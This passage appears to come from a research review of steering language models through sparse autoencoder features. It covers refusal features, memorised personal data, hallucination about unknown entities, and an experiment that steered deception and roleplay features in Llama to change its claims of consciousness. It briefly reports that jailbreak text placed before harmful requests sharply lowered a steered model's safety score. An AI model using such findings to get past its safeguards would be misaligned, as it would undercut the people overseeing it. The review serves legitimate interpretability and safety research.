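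They added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on two knowledge tests held up reasonably well for all 29 features, and outside that range it dropped sharply. Accuracy would also hold up for a feature that had hardly any effect. But several of these features changed the model's answers a great deal between −5 and 5, so their effects are hard to attribute to a general loss of ability.

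Many of the changes were unexpected. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased a gender bias score by 10% and an age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. An anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as its label suggests, but it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased that share by only 3.9 points. Judged by effect alone, the abortion feature would look like the better candidate for representing the model's view of immigration.

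Overlapping directions could explain this, but the model's answers on abortion and immigration are also linked without steering. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) reports a test that used prompts instead. The model chose the anti-immigration answer 16.3% of the time when the prompt told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when the prompt told it that it generally opposed abortion. Prompts about immigration also changed its answers about abortion.

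So the clamp may have acted through a link that the model already had. The model was more likely playing a conservative, as it had more or less been prompted to do, than inferring one view from the other, since a view on the moral status of a fetus doesn't imply a policy on borders. Prompts also had strange side effects. The model gave anti-immigration answers 40.85% of the time when told that it strongly supported abortion rights, more often than when told that it had mixed feelings.

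A feature's effects can be both broad and on-target. A feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories tested without reducing accuracy on the same questions, as its label would suggest. The effect of a political neutrality feature is harder to interpret. It raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Durmus and colleagues take as a sign of neutrality, but a model choosing at random between two options would also give the anti-abortion answer 50% of the time.

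The researchers steered the question as well as the reply, so their results have the same ambiguity as the earlier clamps. They also estimated each rate from only ten sampled answers per question, so small changes, such as the 3.9-point one, may be noise.

### Wrong answers from a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found much greater damage. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. To find a suitable feature, they collected the features active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and clamped them to see which increased refusals most.

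| | No clamp | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals on any of the three knowledge and reasoning tests, so the lower accuracy came from wrong answers. Accuracy also fell in subjects unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. On the MMLU questions, the model became much more likely to pick option C than any other, which looks more like disruption than a change of view about thousands of facts.

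To test whether refusal caused the damage, the researchers clamped a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. The damage was similar or greater. With this feature clamped, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Readers would be unlikely to attribute a belief about comic books to a philosophy feature, but if the feature had been labelled "popular culture", they could easily have mistaken the same false claim for a change of belief. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B also reduced MMLU accuracy from about 68% to 59%.

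The two studies don't really conflict. They used different models, dictionaries and scales of strength, and both found that stronger steering does more harm. But O'Brien and colleagues found a loss of about ten points on MMLU even at the setting they recommended as the best balance. Even if a clamp is strong enough to work and the text still reads well, a researcher can't assume that the clamp is harmless.

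### Predicting and sorting side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would have the most side effects before steering with any of them. For a small push of strength α along a decoder direction d, the activation of a feature j in a later layer changes by about

α(gⱼ·d)

where gⱼ is the gradient of that activation. A direction that lines up with many of these gradients will disturb many later features.

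Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature changed the output scores in the same way in different contexts, and how many later features it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. Simple statistics about each feature predicted both measures better than how often or how strongly it was active did, though less well in Gemma-2-2B than in the other models.

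The best predictor depended on the model. In GPT-2 Small, features with more crowded decoder directions tended to disturb a larger number of later features, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strength of the decoder direction's direct effect on the output words was a better predictor. Duan then tested the method on Llama features it had not been fitted to. Those it predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect than those it predicted to be messy.

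This could keep researchers from wasting time on messy features, but it could mislead someone looking for beliefs. The measure counts every disturbed feature, including those that should change. If a feature carried the belief that ibuprofen is dangerous, clamping it should disturb features for stomach bleeding, alternative drugs and warnings, so a screen for clean features might discard it. Duan also used a strength of only 1, so the predictions may not hold for large clamps.

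It helps to ask which behaviours an intervention should leave unchanged. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, distinguishes three kinds of specificity. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, and control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviour that should not change. It has robust specificity if it still preserves that related behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts.

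Researchers tested directions meant to stop chatbots refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a method designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests lowered its general knowledge score by only 0.01 and its safety score on plain harmful requests from 0.97 to 0.94. Most of the damage appeared only when the researchers put a jailbreak (text written to get around a model's safeguards) before the harmful requests. The steered model then scored 0.30 on safety, compared with 0.55 without steering.

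Goyal and Daumé's distinctions between general, control and robust tests also apply to SAE features, although they didn't test any. For the ibuprofen clamp, a general test might use arithmetic, and a control test might ask whether vitamin C is dangerous at normal doses. A robust test would repeat the vitamin C question with an anxious user or a misleading article in the prompt. If the clamp makes the chatbot call vitamin C dangerous only when the user sounds anxious, it is more likely to have changed the chatbot's caution than its view of ibuprofen.

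### Comparison interventions

These tests show what else a clamp changes. To find out whether the feature itself matters, researchers repeat the experiment with a different intervention.

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Explanation ruled out if only the clamp changes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Runs the same prompts without the clamp | The model would have made the claim anyway |
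| Random direction of equal size | Moves the activation just as far in a random direction | Any push of that size has this effect |
| Random features matched for activity | Uses other features from the same SAE that are active about as often | Any direction in the dictionary has this effect |
| Unrelated feature | Clamps a feature known to do something else | Any strong, meaningful feature has this effect |
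| Difference-in-means direction | Subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it | A simple direction for the topic works just as well |
| Prompt | Asks for the claim or role in words, with no clamp | The model would do the same if told to |

If the experiment replaces the activation with an SAE reconstruction and drops the error term, the baseline should do the same without the clamp. Otherwise, damage from the reconstruction will look like an effect of the feature. For ablation, the comparison features must be about as active as the ablated feature on the same prompts, which was the case in the test by Hoang and colleagues.

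A random direction is a fairly weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given feature. A push of 27 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.4 along that feature's direction, compared with 8 for the overlapping feature described above. The random push is spread over thousands of directions, so it may not move the activation far along any that the model uses.

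The results mostly fit this expectation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features related to a chatbot's persona, compared selected features with random directions at three depths in a model. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21–26% of the features. The random directions that had an effect tended to change the mood of the text, for instance by making it "melancholic". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen likewise found that suppressing features damaged unrelated answers more than random directions did.

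Steering with a random feature can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a refusal feature made models refuse more harmful requests, while steering with a random feature reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests almost to zero. A researcher who had tested only the random feature might have mistaken it for one that represents the belief that requests are harmless.

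### Suppressing personal data

These controls can greatly change a study's conclusion. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models on invented medical notes containing patients' names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They looked for SAE features that would stop the models from revealing these details. The three models, three layers and four kinds of detail gave 36 cases.

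In each case, they chose the feature that most reduced the probability of the correct detail on a few examples, then tested it on other examples. Wherever the feature was active, they subtracted twice its contribution, which reversed the contribution's sign. The usual standard for success was a drop of at least 0.3 in the average log-probability of the detail's tokens, which cuts a typical token's probability by about a quarter. The chosen feature met this standard in 17 of the 36 cases.

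The researchers then moved the activation by the same amount, at the same tokens, in random directions. To pass, a case needed a feature effect at least five times as large as the effect of the random changes, and the correct tokens had to fall far enough in the model's ranking of possible next words. Only one case passed, but three passed when the researchers lowered the required ratio from five to two.

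In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, random directions suppressed patients' names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test examples. So did all 20 directions the researchers drew from the same SAE. The feature did reduce the probability of the names, but nearly any other intervention of that size would have reduced it more.

A feature in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B shows why random directions and other features from the same SAE are both necessary controls. The feature suppressed names far more than random directions did, but 14 of 20 other features from the SAE had an even larger effect. With only the random directions for comparison, a researcher would have concluded that the feature was special. SAE features affect later layers in ways that random directions usually don't.

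The one success was a feature for names in the middle layer of the same model. Its effect was almost 2,000 times that of random directions, and none of 20 other features had a comparable effect. Suppressing it changed accuracy on three knowledge tests by at most one point, while two of the failed interventions lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points. This shows that the standard can be met, and that a feature can have a large effect without general damage.

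In a second test, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active just before the detail, then removed them. For 146 of 150 features, removal had no more or less effect than removing a random direction. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares how much of the model's memory remains after each removal. If both removals leave most of the memory intact, the two amounts are almost the same, so a feature that contributed a modest share of the memory would also fail the test.

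A larger effect than random controls doesn't show what a feature represents, either. The next section describes a feature that tracks whether a model recognises a name. It has a larger effect than random controls but still misleads researchers.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied a random control to the whole dictionary. They trained SAEs on real models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at those values and training adjusted only the rest of the SAE. In another, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

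They then tried to edit facts. In a statement about Paris, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE scored about 0.72 and the partly restricted one 0.73. The SAE with completely random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

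The partly restricted dictionary is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point that training moves it towards. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The success of the completely random directions is more striking. The editing procedure learns which of more than 70,000 features to swap, and with that many to choose from, it can build a useful edit from directions that mean nothing individually.

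Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. It has little bearing on cases where clamping a single feature has a clear effect. But if a researcher changes a model's statements about Paris by editing a large set of learned features, the edit would need to work clearly better than the same procedure with a random dictionary to be good evidence that the features match the model's own concepts.

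### Simple directions and plain prompts

Comparing an SAE with difference-in-means directions and prompts shows whether it is better than simpler methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts taken from SAE feature labels, steering two Gemma 2 models as they followed ordinary instructions. Another model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on including the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

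Prompts had an average steering score of 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means directions and 0.165 for SAE features. The researchers also used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the earlier finding that few features both detect a concept and promote it.

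Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) pursued this point in *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching their activity to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They kept the 50 best matches that also showed some sign of affecting the output, and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature.

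In several settings, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining, had scored in the original benchmark. Prompts still did better overall, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers scored only whether the concept appeared in the reply. Removing the check on output effects made only a modest difference.

The rebuttal shows that some SAE features steer much better than the original average suggested. It doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a researcher names, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts that had a well-matched feature. These concepts may also have been easier, since prompts scored higher on them too. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with LoRA's earlier score on the original concepts.

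Which method performs better matters less for a question about belief, because a feature could carry a belief and still be a poor tool for inserting a topic into replies about something else. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products. If a difference-in-means direction changes the claim as effectively as the feature does, the feature could still carry the belief, but its presence in the dictionary is no extra evidence that it does.

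Prompts are most useful for comparing side effects. In the ibuprofen example, a researcher could ask the same wide range of questions under the clamp and under two prompts. One would tell the chatbot to play a lawyer who never gives medical reassurance, and the other would give it a convincing report that ibuprofen had caused serious harm. The lawyer prompt should make the chatbot cautious about every drug, while the report should mainly change its answers about ibuprofen and closely related drugs. If the clamp's effects resemble those of the lawyer prompt, it has probably changed the chatbot's role, but a change of belief becomes more plausible if they resemble those of the report.

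## Features that change whether a model says it knows something

A chatbot asked where an obscure basketball player was born can name a city or reply that it has no information about him. If it never learned the answer, naming a city is a hallucination, a fluent but unsupported statement. Replying that it has no information is a claim about its own knowledge. Researchers have found features that switch a model from one reply to the other. Such a feature might represent a belief about what the model knows, but it might also just register how familiar a name is, or make the model refuse to answer.

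### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B complete statements about each one, such as who directed the film or which country the city is in. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. As they acknowledge, the sorting is imperfect, because the model can guess a film's genre without knowing the film, or know a player but get the few facts they asked about wrong.

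They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

Here f is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. A feature active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known names.

A feature could score well on players just by responding to something about basketball, so the researchers scored each feature separately on players, films, songs and cities, and ranked features by their lowest score, highest first. After excluding features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, they picked the top feature for known names and the top one for unknown names. Both were in the middle layers.

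The known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active 53% of the time and the known-entity feature 6%. Although the end of a famous title is easy to guess, the features are unlikely to just track how predictable a word is. On ordinary web text, the correlation between each feature's activation and the predictability of the token was below 0.07.

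### Steering the chat model towards refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model and tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They added a feature's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They used a strength between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual vector. To count refusals, they searched the replies for stock phrases about, for example, having no access to real-time information.

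On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, well above the average for ten random features at the same layer and strength. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. The known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals.

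Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the name's last token to the end of the prompt. For the player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made them attend less to a name, even a known one, and steering with the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention changes were significantly larger than those from random features in at least nine of ten comparisons for each feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes from the top unknown-entity feature were significantly larger in only one of the ten.

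This makes the refusals harder to interpret. If steering stops the heads from fetching facts about a famous player, the model may lack those facts when it starts its reply, and "I don't know" would be accurate. Steering would have changed what the model can recall, whether or not it also changed the model's estimate of what it can recall.

The researchers also asked the model a yes/no question about whether it was sure it knew the name. The unknown-entity feature moved the scores towards "no" for known names, and the known-entity feature moved them towards "yes" for unknown ones. This is useful evidence because neither answer is a refusal. But the second shift was slight, and the unsteered model already leaned towards "yes" for names it didn't know. The researchers also didn't test a reversed question, so they can't rule out that the features just push the model towards one of the two words.

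### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, using features from a close relative of the SAE. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activated this group, so the model seems to lean towards refusing by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further.

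When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers boosted the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

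However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was apparently not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also generally had to push features far above their natural activations to get interesting effects, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose these cases because the method had worked on them, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

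The account does explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model refuse. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to inhibit the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to answer, but boosting the known-answer features made it hallucinate.

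### The same features at natural strength

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two features in Gemma 2 2B at the values they take on real questions. They first measured how well each feature separates known from unknown names, using AUROC, the probability that a feature ranks a random pair of names, one known and one unknown, in the right order (chance is 0.5). On new names, the known-entity feature scored 0.87 and the unknown-entity feature 0.75.

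They also reproduced the steering effect. At a strength of 400, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. Searching the same replies for stock phrases gave 92%, so the original scoring method probably overstated the effect somewhat.

The published steering raises the unknown-entity feature to about 118, but the feature's highest value on 400 real questions was 31.7. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, near the top of its usual range, at the last token of the name, the model declined to answer only 1.5 percentage points more often, which could be chance. Setting it to about 118 at the same token made the model decline 12 points more often.

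Even that is much less than the 46 points from the published method, although the two experiments used different questions. The published method also intervenes on the tokens after the name, right before the reply begins. Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature for its activity on names, so most of the original effect may come from tokens they didn't use to choose it.

In another test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model declined to answer the questions about unknown entities 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question to the known one reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying it in the other direction removed 7%. Doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of these effects was clearly different from zero, though 148 pairs may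 be too few to detect a modest effect.

They also compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The common name made the answers 11 points more accurate and the known-entity feature more active. Copying the whole residual vector from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the accuracy gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

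Natural values can have larger effects than these. Setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value at the last token of the prompt raised refusals by 29 points. Che and Li also repeated the paired test with the difference-in-means direction between known and unknown names. In Gemma, giving the unknown question the known question's value along this direction removed 61% of the gap. So Gemma uses something at the name that differs between known and unknown entities, but the SAE feature carries little of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving the known question the unknown question's value reproduced 89% of the gap, but the reverse removed only 7%, possibly because other tokens or layers carry the same information.

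The sharp fall in refusals after the weight edit may be compatible with this result, because the edit applied everywhere, whereas Che and Li changed one token. Zeroing their refusal direction at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity direction could likewise matter in places they didn't test. But a weight edit also deletes anything else the model writes along that direction, and the ten random features were a control only for steering.

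### When fewer refusals mean more guessing

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. Two simpler methods, a linear classifier and a difference-in-means direction, scored 0.887 and 0.859. Vicentino treats these scores as statistically indistinguishable from the feature's. Steering with that feature alone did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

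Ablating 200 features together, 0.3% of the dictionary, did have an effect, which differed by 4 to 8 standard deviations from the effect of the usual control, ablating random sets of 200. Vicentino then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. On known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, while correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. The other replies, presumably refusals and non-answers, must have fallen from 30% to 23%. A researcher who counted only refusals might have concluded that the model had become more confident about what it knew, when it was making up more answers.

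A model that gets only 8% of the questions right at the start hardly seems to know these entities, though. The questions may have been harder than the ones used to sort the entities, or the grading may have been very strict. The rise in wrong answers is stronger evidence than any drop in correct answers, which could be at most 8 points.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found that a feature can track unknown names without controlling refusal. A layer 22 feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 88% of invented names, such as the country "Norlandia", and on no real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the chat model refused. This may be because the main fact-fetching heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22 comes too late to affect them. Many of the invented names were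 also easy to spot, since the length of the name's vector before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly.

### Familiarity in models that never refuse

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve chat models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In every family, a linear classifier could separate real names from invented ones using activations from before the reply. In the two families adapted to Polish, the classifier's score also rose with the number of Wikipedia page views, so it tracked degrees of familiarity. The largest models from three of the families never declined a question in 1,600 answers each. Only Gemma-4-12B did, and it declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Refusal therefore depends on the model's policy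 as well as on familiarity.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along the difference between its mean activations for famous and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. Refusals about famous athletes rose from 24% to 100% when the steering was reversed. The steering vectors were about 13% and 39% of the residual vector's length, much smaller than those in the original Gemma 2 experiments. Steering by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal and often garbled the text. A separate refusal direction in a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction and had no effect on questions about famous athletes.

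This is the best evidence so far that changing familiarity can either increase or reduce refusal. But it comes from one model and 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka used the same athletes to compute the direction and to test it. Brzezinka also applied the push to every token, including those in the reply. As Brzezinka notes, the experiment doesn't show that the model's natural familiarity signal affects whether it refuses. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) also reports sparse directions that change how a model responds to unknown entities, so the basic steering effect isn't limited to one set of features.

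### Belief, familiarity or refusal switch

The evidence for a refusal switch is strongest in the last layers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B along three directions, one of them from an SAE feature. Each direction made most of the model's wrong answers start like a refusal, usually with "As". Only about a third of these replies became refusals, and forcing the model to start that way gave the same proportion. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. These directions seem to control how a reply starts and to have little effect on what the model knows.

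The unknown-entity feature in Gemma doesn't look like a refusal switch in ordinary use. It is active on names in plain sentences, in a base model with nothing to refuse, and it affects how much later attention heads attend to the name. Refusal also has its own features. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma and Llama with features selected for refusal, and random features had much weaker effects. But steering at twice the residual length, just before the reply begins, could make the unknown-entity feature act as a refusal switch whatever it normally does. Near-total refusal at that strength fits all three readings.

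A familiarity signal explains the ordinary behaviour of these features better than a belief about what the model knows. Models can usually recall more about famous names, so a feature that separates known from unknown names may just track how often a name appeared in training. In the Karpathy example, the features were active for his name even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. The model might have wrongly believed that it knew one, so the example doesn't rule out a belief. But familiarity explains the error without assuming that the model also had a false belief about what it knew. It also explains why some models separate familiar from unfamiliar names and still never decline to answer.

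The main evidence that the model has a belief about its own knowledge is that the same features affect both whether it refuses and whether it says it knows a name, as such a belief should. But no one has shown that these features change the model's yes/no answers at natural strength, and Che and Li found that the unknown-entity feature hardly affects refusals at its natural values.

Broader information about whether a question has an answer also often fails to control the reply. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that were unanswerable for reasons such as a missing document. On average, the models leaned towards answering these questions less strongly than they did for answerable ones, but they still preferred to answer 27% of them. The average difference doesn't show that the models had detected the problem in that 27%. However, a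 small classifier that read the components involved in the decision was 12 points more accurate than the models' own preferences, so the models weren't using some of the relevant information.

On this evidence, the features in Gemma 2 2B are best described as markers of familiar and unfamiliar names. The steering results alone don't justify calling them beliefs about what the model knows.

### An experiment that could decide

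Familiarity and knowledge usually go together, so a decisive experiment would have to separate them. Researchers could train a model further on text about invented athletes. Some names would appear thousands of times without any biographical facts, for example in lists of ticket holders. Others would appear only as often as the model needs to learn a birthplace and a team. The three readings then make different predictions about the unknown-entity feature:

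| Test | Belief about its own knowledge | Familiarity signal | Refusal switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent name, no facts learned | Active | Inactive | Active if the model is about to refuse |
| Rare name, facts learned | Inactive | Active | Active if the model is about to refuse |
| Copy its value from an unknown athlete to a known one, then ask which of two athletes the model could write more about | Choice moves away from the known athlete | Choice moves only if the model judges by familiarity | Choice stays the same |

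The copied values should stay within the natural range. The researchers should also try groups of features and several layers, since one feature at one token may carry little of the information. They should keep the intervention on while giving the model a multiple-choice test about the known athlete, with no option to decline. If its accuracy drops, the intervention has blocked access to the facts, and a refusal would accurately reflect what the model can still recall.

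## Features that change what a model says about itself

Researchers can test a chatbot's claim to know where an athlete was born by checking whether it names the right city. They can't check the claim "I am conscious" in this way, because nobody agrees on a test for consciousness in a language model. Looking inside the model is an appealing alternative. If a feature causes a model to give deceptive answers, suppressing that feature might reveal its honest ones.

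In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered features labelled as concerning deception and roleplay in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The model said it was conscious in 96% of runs when they suppressed these features and in 16% when they amplified them. The researchers suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies being conscious, rather than when it claims to be. The steering effect is large, but the experiment lacks most of the controls needed to support this interpretation.

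### The experiment on Llama

Developers train many chatbots to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues first looked for a prompt that would get past these denials without mentioning consciousness. Their self-referential prompt tells the model to "focus on any focus itself", stay with the present state and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model responded, they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models described an experience in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh did so in 66%.

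The researchers compared this with three controls, in which the model wrote a history of Rome, generated ideas about consciousness, or was asked the final question with no preparation. In these controls, six of the models described an experience at most 2% of the time. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which described one in every trial with no preparation.

For Llama, Berg and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire, which covers an intermediate layer according to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. They chose features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential prompt, they added a multiple of a feature to the activations while the model wrote, asked it "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly, directly and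 authentically.

They swept six features one at a time, with ten runs at each strength. The paper's text leaves out the unsteered rate, but a web page that Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) published about the experiments includes it. Averaged over the six features, the rates of "yes" were:

| Strength | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is conscious | 85% | 75% | 43% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 10% |

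In the main test, the researchers suppressed or amplified two to four randomly chosen deception and roleplay features at once, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. The model said it was conscious in 48 of 50 runs with suppression and 8 of 50 with amplification. Under each of the three control prompts, it never reported an experience in 20 runs with either suppression or amplification.

They then applied the same steering to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of the answers truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. Suppression gave the higher score in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare.

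### Why the denials might be the roleplay

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model claimed to be conscious because it was playing a part for the user, amplifying roleplay features should make it claim this more often, but it did so less often. The features also affected truthfulness on ordinary questions. Berg and colleagues infer that the features seem to concern honesty in general, and that the model therefore appears to be less honest when it denies being conscious than when it affirms it.

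One objection is that suppressing the features just weakens the model's training, so a model trained to deny consciousness would stop denying it, whatever it represents about itself. Berg and colleagues reply that suppression should then also bring out other behavior that training discourages. They steered the model on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, with 20 trials each, and had the replies scored from 1 to 5. Under suppression, the average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35.

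This is a good reply to the claim that suppression undoes training across the board, but a weaker one to the claim that it loosens one shallow habit. Refusing to write violent text is probably much harder to dislodge than a standard disclaimer about consciousness, which the prompt alone had already overcome in 30% of runs. On discouraged content, amplification raised the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05 and the political score from 1.35 to 1.90. The objection implies the opposite effect, but these increases show that the features affect more than honesty.

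Berg and colleagues also point out that generating ideas about consciousness did not produce the claims, so association with the topic alone can't explain them. When they asked the GPT, Claude and Gemini models for five adjectives describing their current state, the answers resembled each other more after the self-referential prompt (average cosine similarity 0.657) than after the controls (0.587 to 0.628). The difference is small, and typical adjectives such as "focused", "present" and "disciplined" repeat words from the prompt. Since the researchers didn't steer these models, the adjectives aren't evidence about Llama's features.

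If Llama's ordinary denials were roleplay driven by these features, suppressing the features should also have reduced denials under the control prompts, but the model kept denying experience. Berg and colleagues could answer that the model has something to report only during self-referential processing, so its denials at other times are honest. But they also cite the near-identical disclaimers under the control prompts as a sign that denials are scripted, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same replies honest.

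The paper doesn't claim that the model is conscious. It acknowledges that a model could also write about its experience by imitating human writing, without representing this as roleplay. Suppressing roleplay features would then leave the imitation in place. This explanation fits the results about as well as honest self-report does.

### Labels about deception

The argument assumes that the labels describe what the features cause. One of the six features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If amplifying it did what its label suggests, Llama should have hidden that it was an AI, and claiming to be conscious would have been a natural way to do so. According to Berg and colleagues' figures, Llama never claimed to be conscious at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6. With several features amplified, its typical replies described it as a program or a machine.

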